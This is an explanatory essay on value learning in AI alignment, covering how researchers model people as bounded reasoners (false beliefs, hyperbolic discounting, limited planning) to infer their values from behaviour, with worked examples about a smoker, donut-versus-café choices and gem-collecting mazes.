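# Modelling People as Bounded Reasoners to Infer What They Would Want After Reflection

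## The problem: what people do, what they want, and what they would want on reflection

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, and they often treat people's choices as evidence of those values. This evidence is imperfect because people act on false beliefs, run out of time to think, and make some kinds of mistake repeatedly. One proposal treats a person as a *bounded reasoner*, an agent that makes mistakes because it pursues goals with limited information, time, memory and computation. A system with a good model of those limits could infer a person's values from their actions, then apply some standard of good reasoning to estimate what the person would value after reflection. The usual methods for fine-tuning language models on human preferences attempt neither step. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), they substitute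 preferences for values and treat those preferences as uniform and static.

### A smoker who wants to quit

A woman who smokes a pack a day tells her doctor that she wants to stop. What she values now may differ from what she does or what she says. She may care about her health but give in to her craving every evening, or she may like smoking and say she wants to stop only to please the doctor. What she would value on reflection may be different again. If she had good information about the risks, time to think, and some experience of life without cigarettes, she might become more determined to quit. She might also decide that the worry had been other people's all along and that smoking is worth the risk to her.

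Her situation is common. In *Adult Smoking Cessation*, VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues analysed a US national survey from 2022, when about 28.8 million adults smoked. They found that 67.7% wanted to quit and 53.3% had tried in the past year, but only 8.8% had recently succeeded. An observer who inferred smokers' values directly from their behaviour would conclude that hardly any wanted to stop. Behaviour would also be a poor guide to differences by education. Smokers without a high-school diploma and smokers with a graduate degree were about equally likely to want to quit (64.3% and 67.8%), but only 4.0% of the first group succeeded, compared with 16.8% of the second. The graduates are unlikely to have wanted to quit four times as much. Access to treatment is one likelier reason for the gap, since insurance rules and drug shortages make treatment harder for some people to get.

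What people say they want is not much more reliable as evidence than what they do. VanFrank and colleagues warn that the wish to give a respectable answer may have biased the survey responses. Among smokers aged 18 to 24, more had tried to quit in the past year (74.4%) than said they were interested in quitting (56.5%). Perhaps some had tried, failed and stopped wanting to quit.

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared how well people's choices and their written instructions predict what they choose later. The 267 subjects chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf, and then made 13 more choices themselves. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 74% of the later choices from the earlier ones and 71% from the instructions. Two past choices were enough to match the accuracy of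 the instructions. Much of the problem was how subjects wrote their instructions, because instructions that an AI wrote for the same task did about as well as the choice data. Subjects also had to pick whether an agent using their choices or one using their instructions should act for them, and they did little better than chance at picking the better one.

Ellis and Huang scored both agents on how well they matched subjects' later choices, so an agent was rewarded for repeating someone's mistakes. The result therefore doesn't show that behaviour is the better guide to values. Choices had their largest advantage among subjects who often showed Allais-type patterns. In one such pattern, a person prefers a sure prize to a gamble on a bigger one, then switches to the gamble when the chances of both prizes shrink by the same factor. That switch violates expected utility theory, the standard account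 of rational choice under risk. The match rate would be the same whether these subjects' instructions failed to convey what they wanted or conveyed it and their choices fell short.

### Terms

A person's *policy* is the full description of what she would do in every situation she could face. It covers whether she smokes after dinner, what she would do if the price of cigarettes doubled, and what she would tell a survey-taker who rang. Her policy therefore includes what she does and says, but not what she values. Researchers usually represent her values as a *reward function* (or utility function), a numerical measure of how much she values each outcome or action. The *planner* is the process, with all its biases and limits, that turns a reward function into a policy. If R is the reward function and p is the planner, the policy is π = p(R). An observer sees at best π, but wants to know R.

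An *error model* is the part of a model of a person that treats some of her choices as mistakes and specifies what kind they are. The simplest one in wide use is *softmax choice*, also called Boltzmann or noisy rationality, in which a person is more likely to choose better actions but makes mistakes at random. Under this model, a woman who smokes twenty cigarettes a day must value smoking highly, because random mistakes would not happen seven thousand times a year. An error model with a term for addiction can instead count each of those cigarettes as a mistake.

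*Reflection* means reconsidering one's beliefs, reasoning and values. Not every change of mind is an improvement, so the proposal also needs a *standard of reflection*, a rule for which changes count as improvements. A *reflectively endorsed value* is a value the person would hold after reasoning that meets this standard.

### Bounded rationality

The idea of a bounded reasoner goes back to Herbert Simon. Economists had imagined an agent with complete information about the options, perfect foresight of their consequences, and the ability to work out which was best, however hard the calculation. In 1955 Simon proposed replacing this agent with behaviour that real organisms could manage, given the information and computing capacity they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces that phrase to his work of 1957. His best-known substitute for maximising is *satisficing*,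 which means going through the options until one meets a preset level of good enough, and taking it. He argued partly from chess, where calculating the best move exactly would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe, and there is little reason to expect everyday problems to be easier. I. J. Good had observed in 1952 that following the rules of rational choice takes time and effort, so a real agent has an interest in keeping both down. The statistician Leonard Savage later gave the example of someone who must bet on a remote digit of π. According to the theory, that person ought to compute the digit, even if the computing costs more than the prize.

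This changes what counts as evidence about people's values, since a wrong guess about a digit of π does not show that the guesser wanted to lose. It also raises the question of what counts as an error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a descriptive theory of how people decide from a normative standard for judging their decisions, and both from prescriptive advice suited to their capacities. An error model needs a description and a standard, but observing people supplies only the description. For example, in prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of choice under risk, losses weigh more than equal gains (a recent meta-analysis puts the average ratio at 1.97), and small probabilities get more weight than their numerical value. Views differ on whether the extra weight on small probabilities is an error. On the traditional view, people misjudge the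 odds. On another view, they know the odds but prefer to act as if the odds were different, so the weighting is a preference and needs no correction.

### The easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, isolated the difficulty in a 2015 post, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, by assuming away every practical obstacle. He supposed that we have unlimited computation and the person's complete policy, a lookup table of what she would do after any sequence of observations. The task is then to "find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants".

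Rohin Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) shows how generous these terms are. The investigator may place a person in an arbitrarily complicated simulated world, with false memories of the life that led there, and observe what they do. The setup also excludes the problems of an AI acting on a half-learned goal and of situations missing from the data. In the smoker's case, the table would hold her behaviour at every price and in any company, along with her answer to every possible question, but it still would not record which of her choices were mistakes.

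Christiano expected ordinary AI progress to produce good predictions of human behaviour, and focused on what would remain unsolved. AI can now largely make such predictions. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) introduced Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024, since updated with newer models), Park, Zou and colleagues collected two-hour interviews and survey answers from 1,052 US adults. Given this material, a frontier model predicted 72.8% of the same people's answers to other questions on a large social survey. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated 79.5% of their own answers.

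### Why a perfect model only imitates

Christiano writes that greater accuracy leads "to human mimicry and no farther". Even a system that modelled the smoker perfectly would light her next cigarette if it did whatever the model predicted.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model that perfectly imitates a group of experts cannot get a higher expected reward than the best of them. Suppose k experts each respond to a situation x with a probability distribution fᵢ(y|x) over actions y, and each contributes equally to the data. A model that fits the pooled data perfectly learns the average of the k distributions. Because expected reward is linear in these probabilities, the model's expected reward is the average of the experts' expected rewards, which cannot exceed the highest of them.

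The same work contains what looks like a counterexample. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on chess games between players rated at most 1000, and it played at about 1500. It improved on them by nearly always playing the move it gave the highest probability, instead of sampling moves in the proportions it had learned. If a player finds the best move 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% evenly over six different blunders, always taking the most common move removes every blunder. But this rule is itself an error model, because it assumes that mistakes, unlike right answers, are scattered over many options. The smoker's most common choice is to smoke, so the rule would have her smoke every time.

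Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, explored the limits of this with simulated experts. When 100 experts each knew a fifth of the facts and made their errors independently, a model that learned from their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly. But real people who know little about a subject often share misconceptions, and voting doesn't remove an error that most voters make. A model can still beat its sources by drawing on whoever knows the subject, provided people write more about what they know than about what they don't, which is another assumption about where the mistakes lie. In chess and trivia, anyone can check whether such an assumption improved a model's results by playing the games or looking up the facts, but there is no comparable way to score a model's conclusions about what the smoker wants.

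So the error model is, in Christiano's words, "the main affair". It determines which parts of a person's policy an AI should discard and which it should keep. A crude error model is enough for narrow tasks such as driving from A to B, where the goal is plain and the lapses are ordinary. Christiano doubted that one would be enough for designing a city or running a company. The error models then in use mostly added random noise to rational choice, whereas human decisions come from a messy set of interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. The most principled answer to what the brain is optimising may well be reproductive success, which is not the goal we were trying to infer. Better prediction does not help either, because a more accurate model captures good and bad decisions alike. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof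 by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a preference for simpler models is not enough to separate what people want from their mistakes.

A bad error model can leave out something a person cares about. Park and colleagues tested their simulated people on economic games, including the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to share with another. Across the games, the simulations leaned more towards the choice that earns the most money than the real participants did, and the interviews did not eliminate this bias. This is a failure of prediction, but treating the simulations as corrected versions of the participants would be worse, because it would count the participants' generosity as a mistake.

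### From behaviour to values, and from values to reflection

The proposal has to infer a person's present values from their behaviour, and then infer from those the values they would endorse on reflection. The two steps need different assumptions, and the data don't supply them for either step.

Suppose we have the right error model for the smoker. Addiction explains her evening cigarettes, and she currently values her health, the calm that smoking brings, and the company of friends who smoke. We still wouldn't know what she would value after thinking it over. We would have to decide whether a change of heart should count if it follows a film of a lung operation, a month of talking to former smokers, or three days of nicotine withdrawal. The error model can't settle this because it covers only failures to get what she values now. The same question would arise even for someone who never made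 a mistake in pursuing her goals.

Her wish to be rid of the craving is a *higher-order preference*, a preference about one's own preferences or about how one decides. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) place such preferences in a layer of long-term commitments and identity, above short-term wants and practical goals and below abstract values. If we let the wish decide the matter because it belongs to a higher layer than the craving, we have already adopted a standard of reflection. Kanwal and Tran give a reason to hesitate over that standard, since they argue that preferences change in every layer, partly through the interactions in which people express them.

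The two steps are easy to confuse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend treating many biases as the sensible use of limited computation, and giving more weight to decisions that people make after longer deliberation. These are premises about error, since they concern which choices are good evidence of present values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also associate a person's preferences with how she would act if she were more thoughtful, reflective and informed. That goes further, and requires a view about which changes would make her so.

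In the discussion under Shah's post, a commenter suggested a way around the problem. The AI could first learn only how a person wants her life to go while she works out her values, such as living somewhere safe with time to think and people to talk to. It could then infer her values from the lives she would prefer under those conditions. (Christiano's alternative, a guided process of deliberation, also avoids inferring values directly from present behaviour.) Shah replied that this was also an error model, in which people may be mistaken about everything except what they say about how they want their lives to go. The commenter agreed that people are almost certainly mistaken about that too. For instance, they ask for freedom from manipulation partly because they do not know how to let an AI argue with them safely. Shah thought the result might still be close enough for a great future.

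In the same exchange, Shah agreed that people could end up with different considered goals depending on which of two convincing moral arguments they heard. Christiano's lookup table contains both outcomes for the smoker, as things she would say after different conversations. Choosing between them requires a standard of reflection, which the table does not include.

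## Inferring values from biased choices and false beliefs

An error model for the smoker could start from failings that psychologists have already described. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) founded this approach in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. They modelled false beliefs and giving in to temptation, and inferred both a person's values and these failings from the same actions.

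Their method is a form of *inverse planning*, which infers an agent's goals and beliefs from its actions by running a model of its decision-making backwards. The cognitive scientists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed in 2009 that people understand one another this way. If we see a man get up and open the fridge, we suppose he is hungry and thinks there is food inside. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys similar methods developed by economists and machine-learning researchers, which generally assume that the person plans well, apart from some randomness. Earlier work on inverse planning had allowed for false beliefs, and Evans and colleagues added temptation.

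### Running a model of choice backwards

The investigator starts with a planning program that takes a person's utilities, beliefs and weaknesses and returns the probability of each action in each situation. They draw up a large set of candidate people, each with a different combination of utilities, beliefs and weaknesses, and give each candidate a prior probability. They then run the program for every candidate and record how probable it makes the actions that the real person took. Bayes' rule multiplies this figure by the prior and rescales the results, which shifts probability towards candidates who would probably have acted as the real person did.

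The planning program uses softmax choice. In situation s, the agent takes action a with probability

C(a; s) ∝ exp(α · EU(s, a)),

where EU(s, a) is the expected utility of the action and α controls the noise. At α = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as α grows it comes ever closer to always taking the best action. With α = 1, an agent choosing between options worth 8 and 5 picks the better one about 95% of the time. If the options are worth 8 and 7.9, it picks the better one only 52% of the time. Softmax agents therefore make many cheap mistakes and few expensive ones.

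The expected utility of an action includes whatever follows from it, and that depends on what the agent does next:

EU(s, a) = U(s, a) + E[EU(s′, a′)].

Here U is the utility function, s′ is the resulting situation, and a′ is the action the agent expects to take there. To plan, the agent has to predict its own later choices, and those predictions can be wrong.

### A preference that reverses on the way to lunch

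People often plan to do something and then abandon the plan when the moment comes. The standard model of this is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which an outcome at delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full utility, where k sets how steep the discount is. The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, so an extra day's wait matters much more when the outcome is due today than when it is a month away.

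Suppose Alice values a donut at 5 and a meal at a vegetarian café at 8, and k = 1. The donut shop is three steps away, and the café is two steps further along the same road. At the start, the donut is worth 5/(1 + 3) = 1.25 to her and the café 8/(1 + 5) = 1.33, so she sets out for the café. When she reaches the donut shop, the delays are 0 and 2. The donut is now worth 5 and the café 8/(1 + 2) = 2.67, so she goes in for the donut.

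This reversal could not happen under *exponential discounting*, the usual assumption in economics and machine learning, where each step of delay multiplies value by the same factor γ. The café is always two steps further away than the donut, so Alice compares 8γ² with 5 wherever she stands. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) restates the economist Robert Strotz's 1955 result that exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

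| Discounting | Donut and café at the start | Donut and café at the door | What Alice does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 1.25 and 1.33 | 5 and 2.67 | Sets out for the café, eats a donut |
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 3.65 and 4.72 | 5 and 6.48 | Sets out for the café, eats there |
| Exponential, γ = 0.7 | 1.72 and 1.34 | 5 and 3.92 | Sets out for a donut, eats it |

Alice is what economists call a *naive* agent. She assumes that at the door she will still see things as she does now. A *sophisticated* agent has the same discount curve but predicts her own choices correctly. Evans and colleagues capture the difference with one change to the formula. They add the delay d to the agent's calculation:

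EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)].

The naive agent predicts her next action a′ as if she would still evaluate it as a future action, at delay d + 1, whereas the sophisticated agent correctly predicts that she will evaluate it at delay 0 when the time comes to choose.

Beth, who is sophisticated, knows that if she takes Alice's road she will end up with a donut. Suppose a detour around the shop adds one step to the walk to the café. If she values the café at 8, the detour is worth 8/7 = 1.14, less than the 1.25 she expects from the donut, so she deliberately heads for the donut shop. If she values the café at 9, the detour is worth 9/7 = 1.29, so she takes it. The detour looks inefficient, but it is her only way to reach the café.

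Real people take such precautions with *commitment devices*, which are arrangements they make, and sometimes pay for, to take options away from their later selves. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) gives the example of paying a personal trainer to get you out of bed at six. An agent who could carry out yesterday's plan unaided would have no reason to pay. The paper explains reversals differently, as a conflict between two mental systems, one focused on immediate gratification and the other on the long term.

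### What the path reveals

Suppose an observer knows that Alice values a donut at 5, that she is naive with k = 1, and that her choices contain no noise. She set out for the café, so its value V must satisfy V/6 > 1.25, or V > 7.5. She gave in at the door, so V/3 < 5, or V < 15. Evans and colleagues' program produces the same kind of result from a similar path. If the agent is naive, she must value the café more than the donut, because she headed for it, but not by enough to resist the donut once she was near it.

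Alice chose the café over the donut at the start and the donut over the café at the door. An observer who models errors only as random noise must treat one of these choices as a slip. With the true values of 8 and 5 and α = 1, the probability of this pair of choices is 95% times 5%, or about 4.5%. It is highest, at 25%, if the two meals are worth the same to her or if α is so low that her values hardly affect what she does. The observer will therefore conclude that she doesn't care where she eats or that she acts almost at random. A naive discounter with the same values and the same noise would make these choices about 47% of the time.

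More data can make this worse, as with the smoker's daily cigarettes. If Alice has a donut five days in a row and the observer records only where she eats, the observer concludes that she prefers donuts, because random slips are very unlikely to explain all five choices (about one chance in four million if the café is worth 3 more to her).

Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman's talk slides on *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* give an example of procrastination. You promise to comment on a friend's draft, which will take a tedious day, and then put it off every day until the deadline. An agent who planned well would either do the work promptly or never promise. An observer who assumes you plan well has to attribute the broken promise to a lot of noise, and infers that you care little about helping. If the observer allows for discounting instead, the estimate of how much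 you care is still low but higher, because temptation explains part of the delay.

### Inferring the whole agent

In practice the observer knows neither k nor whether Alice is naive, and Alice may be wrong about the world. Evans and colleagues represent her beliefs as a probability distribution over the possible states of the world, which she updates by Bayes' rule as she sees more. She might think that a shop is probably open, for instance, and find out at the door that it is closed. A complete agent is then a list of five things,

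θ = (b, U, Y, k, α).

These are her initial beliefs b, her utilities U, her type Y (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), her discount rate k and her noise parameter α. After seeing her take the actions a₀, …, a_T, the observer has the posterior

P(θ | a₀, …, a_T) ∝ P(a₀, …, a_T | θ) · P(θ).

The prior P(θ) is uniform over a bounded range for each component. Evans and colleagues divided the continuous quantities into a grid and computed the posterior exactly by enumerating every combination.

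In the previous section's terms, U is the reward function and the other four components make up the planner. The inference covers both at once, but it includes only planners that this list can describe. If Alice ate the donut because a colleague was watching, or because she had forgotten that the café existed, the posterior will still divide all its probability among temptation, false belief, preference and noise.

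### Comparing the model with human judges

Nobody can look up Alice's true utilities, so Evans and colleagues compared their program's inferences with people's, assuming that people are good at inferring what others want in simple, everyday situations. Their map was a small grid with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain, with one branch slightly closer to the starting point than the other. One path, like Alice's, headed for the café but ended at the further donut shop. The other, like Beth's, took a long way round to the café.

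In the first experiment, 120 subjects in two groups saw these paths. They knew that the agent had accurate information, and they had watched two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They then scored, from 1 to 3, four explanations that Evans and colleagues had taken from the most common answers in a pilot study. Giving in to temptation scored highest for Alice's path and avoiding temptation scored highest for Beth's, ahead of explanations such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk. So people readily explain behaviour in terms of temptation. But the earlier trips had made it almost obvious which restaurant the agent liked, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether subjects could have inferred it themselves.

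In the second experiment, subjects saw a single path, with no earlier trips and no assurance that the agent was well informed. Alice's path was shown to 31 subjects and Beth's to 40. They wrote their own explanations, which Evans and colleagues sorted into temptation, false belief, preference and other. One subject wrote of the donut shop that "the temptation was too much to fight", but most gave other explanations, such as that the agent did not know about the closer branch or liked the further one better. The program also ranked false beliefs and preferences above temptation. Temptation explains Alice's path only if the café's value falls within a narrow range, as the limits of 7.5 and 15 illustrate, whereas the other explanations work for a wider range of values. The program and the subjects agreed on the three leading explanations, but this was not a hard test, since the only other category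 was a catch-all that few answers fell into.

The third experiment was directly about values. Fifty subjects saw three trips by one agent, who ate at the donut chain twice and took Beth's detour to the café once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. The detour counted as strong evidence because someone who simply liked donuts would have no reason to make it, while someone who preferred the café could still give in to temptation on the other two trips. The probability rose when Evans and colleagues made high noise less likely in the prior. A version of the program without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café trip as noise.

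Evans and colleagues present the 54% of subjects who chose the café as agreement with the program, but this is weak support. Their margin of 7 percentage points either way includes an even split, and the usual formula for fifty yes-or-no answers gives a margin about twice as wide. The 54% also measures something different from the program's 0.59. If every subject had believed with probability 0.59 that the café was the favourite, and had answered accordingly, all fifty would have chosen it. The result does count against the rule that people like best whatever they pick most often, since at most 46% of the subjects followed it.

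Inferences that agree with human judges could still be wrong, because the judges might share a mistaken theory of why people act as they do. Evans and colleagues said that finding another way to evaluate the inferences was a priority for future work.

### When several explanations fit

Suppose the noodle shop is on Beth's detour and is closed today. She may have taken the detour to avoid the donut shop. She may equally have wanted noodles, not known the shop was closed, and settled for the café when she found out. In the second case, we can infer little from her lunch about how she would choose between noodles and vegetables, and nothing about temptation.

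The posterior includes both explanations and how they depend on each other. If Beth was confident that the noodle shop was open, her path suggests that she likes noodles a lot, since otherwise she would not have headed there. If she knew it was closed, her path is equally probable whether she loves noodles or hates them. Her taste for noodles and her belief about the shop therefore have to be inferred together, and further observations of the same walk won't separate them. The difference matters because a helpful assistant would tell her about the closure if she thought the shop was open, but keep her away from donuts if she knew it was closed.

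Knowledge from outside the data can break such ties. If we know what someone wants, we can infer what they believe. In a study described by Rawat and Rust, Anderson and colleagues could safely assume that a professional tennis player who is serving wants to win the game. This let them infer from the serves what the players believed about their chances with each kind of serve. They concluded that distorted beliefs explained the players' suboptimal play. We can't do the same for smokers, because what they want is what we are trying to infer.

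An investigator can also choose what to observe. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) develops methods for picking the environments in which a person's actions would reveal most about the limits on their planning. In Beth's case, the investigator could put a sign at the starting point saying that the noodle shop is closed, and if she still took the detour, that would show she was not going for noodles.

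Mistakes can even help an observer infer what someone values. An unbiased agent who valued the café at 8 and the donut at 5 would walk to the café, and an observer would learn only that the café is worth more than 5. Alice's lapse narrows the café's value to between 7.5 and 15, provided that the observer models her weakness correctly. *Human irrationality* (2021) makes the same point with an agent near a dangerous hole. A rational agent keeps away regardless of the rewards on the far side, so its behaviour reveals nothing about them, but an over-optimistic agent takes the risk and goes for the larger reward, which shows which one it prefers.

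*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves a related result for yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, where a person's preferences are how bad they think one kind of mistake is compared with the other. These preferences are easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain. For example, a cautious doctor and a bold one would prescribe the same treatment in clear cases, so an observer can only tell them apart by their choices in borderline cases. The paper also shows that an observer can recover preferences exactly even from some people who decide suboptimally.

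### Later work

Evans and colleagues had to think of each bias before they could look for it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data instead. They trained a neural network to imitate how simulated agents planned, including naive, sophisticated, short-sighted and overconfident ones, on tasks with known rewards. They then held the network fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained the agents' behaviour on new tasks. Learning the planner did better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network only approximated the agents' planning, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, such systems would need some built-in knowledge of human biases.

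Other work models more failings. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, deal with people whose feedback on a robot's behaviour is misleading because they have false beliefs about what its actions will do. For example, someone who wrongly thinks a robot will spill a full cup may object when it picks one up, even though they would like the drink. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) covers biases in what people pay attention to, and other models cover limits on search and computation.

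The set of possible goals has also grown. Evans and colleagues needed utilities for only a few restaurants, whereas *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) infers a demonstrator's intention as a short computer program that can describe subgoals, their order and physical constraints. This lets robots learn tasks from a few demonstrations. The method tests each candidate program against a planner with bounded rationality, so it need not treat a clumsy movement as part of the goal.

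The larger field has mostly studied rational agents. According to Rawat and Rust, its biggest published application inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. They find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of boundedly rational agents, or on telling whether a person's poor choices come from an inability to optimise or from false beliefs.

### What the inference recovers

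If the method works, it estimates U, the utilities a person has now, with the effects of false beliefs, discounting and noise removed. The Future of Life Institute, which funded the research, lists among its aims finding out whether the approach could let an AI learn all of human values. Even a perfect estimate of U would complete only the first of the proposal's two steps, because it leaves out reflection. Evans's 2015 thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, distinguishes a person's actual preferences from their informed ones. Correcting for a false belief about a closed shop brings the estimate closer to the informed preferences, but only for the facts that the model includes.

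The estimate also depends on a premise that the data do not test. The posterior may show that Alice has utilities of 8 and 5 and a discount rate of 1. To conclude that she really prefers the café, one has to assume that U expresses what she values and that k is a defect in how she pursues it. Someone who thinks people are entitled to care more about the present could accept the same posterior and conclude that she wanted the donut when she was at the shop's door and was right to buy it.

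There are reasons to treat the café as the better choice. Alice planned to eat there, and people like Beth go to some trouble to stop themselves from giving in. But the detour shows only what Beth wants at the start of the walk, and she would disagree once she was at the shop door. Skalse and Abate describe a third type of agent, which they call *resolute*, who keeps to her initial preferences and walks past the shop. They do not say that her choice is the correct one. They write that once preferences reverse over time, there is no longer an unambiguous sense in which one policy is better than another.

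Requiring only that Alice be consistent, meaning that she discounts the future at a constant rate, doesn't settle where she should eat, because the answer depends on the rate. As the table shows, she should go to the café if γ is 0.9 and have the donut if it is 0.7, and her actual behaviour fits neither. More generally, Skalse and Abate prove that even with unlimited data and a known discount curve, an agent's behaviour in almost any environment is compatible with different rewards, under which different policies can be optimal once the discounting changes. Evans and colleagues remove much of this ambiguity by restricting utility to a handful of restaurants, but that restriction is another assumption about what Alice could care about.

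Discounting may come from noisy forecasts rather than time preference. In *Myopia and Discounting* (2017), the economists Gabaix and Laibson study agents who are perfectly patient but can only forecast the future with noise. Such an agent does best to shift her forecasts towards what she would have expected beforehand, which makes her behave much as if she were impatient. If Alice is like this, her choices at the door are a sensible response to not knowing how good lunch at the café will be, rather than the result of a taste for the present or a weak will. Better information would then do more for her than help with self-control.

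Even the noise term can be interpreted in two ways. Rawat and Rust point out that researchers who infer rewards by Bayes' rule treat the randomness in softmax choice as error, while economists use the same formula to describe people who always choose correctly given circumstances the researcher cannot see. On the economists' interpretation, a choice that looks like an error by Alice may be correct because, for example, she skipped breakfast. *Three anchorings*, a post on separating biases from preferences, describes three situations in which people put different prices on chocolates that differ in one detail. It classes one price difference as clearly a bias, another as debatable and the third as a real preference. Similarly, two observers could agree on the smoker's beliefs, utilities and discount rate and still disagree about whether to hide her cigarettes.

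## Modelling limits on planning and computation

People make some mistakes because they have not thought enough, or cannot. A commenter on Christiano's post gave a more extreme version of Savage's bet on a remote digit of π. Someone must say whether the digit is even, knowing that a wrong answer means a bullet in the foot, and answers wrongly. An observer who assumes that people always choose what is best for them has to conclude that this person wanted the injury, while one who allows for limited computation can conclude that the calculation was too hard.

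Adding random noise to the first observer's model does not correct his inference. Suppose he starts with a one-in-a-million probability that the person wants the injury. Under softmax choice, a person who badly wants to keep their foot almost never answers wrongly. If the difference in utility times α is 20, the chance of a wrong answer is about two in a billion, so after one wrong answer the wish for injury is nearly 500 times as probable as the alternative. The second observer assumes that the person had to guess. A guess is equally likely to be wrong whatever the person wants, so he learns nothing about their wishes from it. He learns much more if they turn down a direct offer of a bullet in the foot, because that question is easy. In general, a model like the second observer's gives most weight to choices that people can understand.

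The commenter also sketched a formal version. A bounded optimiser c is a function that takes a utility function u and an observation o and returns an action, within limits on running time and program length. It has the role of the planner. The AI starts with a prior Π over utility functions and bounded optimisers, updates it by Bayes' rule as it watches the person, and then pursues the average of the candidate utility functions, weighted by their probability:

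u_H(w) = Σ Π(u, c | o, a) · u(w),

where the sum runs over all pairs of u and c, and w is a possible state of the world. The commenter admitted that "a lot of the magic" was in Π, which has to favour optimisers that are fast and roughly right over ones that are slow or hopeless. A reply agreed that people are bounded agents and said that removing this magic was the open problem. Another commenter wanted to extend the idea to reversals like Alice's, which might reflect the cost of working out what one's later self will want.

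### Planning a few steps at a time

One way to fill in Π is to describe how people plan. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models someone who plans a little way ahead, carries out that plan, and then plans again. In one of its test worlds, an agent walks through a maze to collect one of three coloured gems. Locked doors block the way, and each key works only once.

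Each time the agent plans, it draws a search budget at random, which limits how many possible situations it can examine. Very small and very large budgets are unlikely, and with the main settings the average is around 40. The agent picks which situation s to examine next with probability

P(s) ∝ exp(−f(s, g)/γ),

where f(s, g) is the cost of getting to s plus a rough guess at the remaining distance to the goal g, and γ controls how random the search is. When the budget runs out, the agent follows the path to the last situation it examined. It plans again when it reaches the end of that path or meets something unexpected.

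An agent like this can get stuck by using its only key on the first door between it and the blue gem, then finding that it needed two other keys to get any further. An observer who uses the model to reason from actions to goals can still infer that the agent wanted the blue gem. The observer keeps a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. It drops hypotheses that no longer fit the agent's actions and extends the remaining plans only when the agent reaches the end of them, which saves a great deal of computation. In Gordon's *Building machines that better understand human goals* (2020), Vikash Mansinghka, one of the researchers, says that to infer someone's goals "you don't need to think further ahead than they do".

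Eight people watched ten of these walks, six of which included blunders, and judged which gem the agent was after. Their average judgements correlated with the model's inferences at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a softmax model. In a more direct test, five people acted in the test worlds themselves. Three quarters of the way through each attempt, the method's best guess at the goal was right 79% of the time in the gem maze and 73% of the time in a game of spelling words with blocks. Random guessing would have been right 33% and 20% of the time, since there were three possible gems and five possible words. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) models an observer who comes up with possible goals from what the agent has done so far, instead of choosing from a short list. For example, a block marked "i" on top of one marked "n" suggests the word "pink".

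Tan Zhi-Xuan told Gordon that AI systems that ignore such mistakes might take our failure to reach a goal as evidence that we never wanted it.

### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, kept this account of planning and added two more kinds of mistake. People may briefly pursue the wrong goal, as when they misspell a word, and they may fail to do what they planned, as when they drop a block. The agent's part of the model has four lines:

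g₀ ~ P(g₀)

gₜ ~ P(gₜ | gₜ₋₁, g₀)

pₜ ~ P(pₜ | sₜ₋₁, pₜ₋₁, gₜ₋₁)

aₜ ~ P(aₜ | sₜ, pₜ)

The first line draws the agent's intended goal, g₀. The second gives the goal it is pursuing at time t. At each step, the agent has a small probability of confusing g₀ with a similar goal or, if it is already confused, of recovering. The third line updates the plan p, using the limited search described above. The fourth picks the action, usually the planned one but occasionally a random one. Two further lines describe how the situation s changes and how much of it the observer sees. The observer tries to infer g₀.

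Alanqary and colleagues tested the model in the gem maze and the spelling game, with 16 animations for each, against the judgements of 18 people in the first experiment and 27 in the second. The model's inferences correlated with the average human judgement at 0.87 and 0.86. In one animation, the agent stacks the letters "paer". Both people and the model inferred that it was trying to spell "pear", but a softmax model gave "reap" a higher probability because that word takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". In another animation, the agent wastes a key on the way to the red gem. People recognised at that moment that it wanted the red gem, while the softmax model's probabilities shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could now reach without a key.

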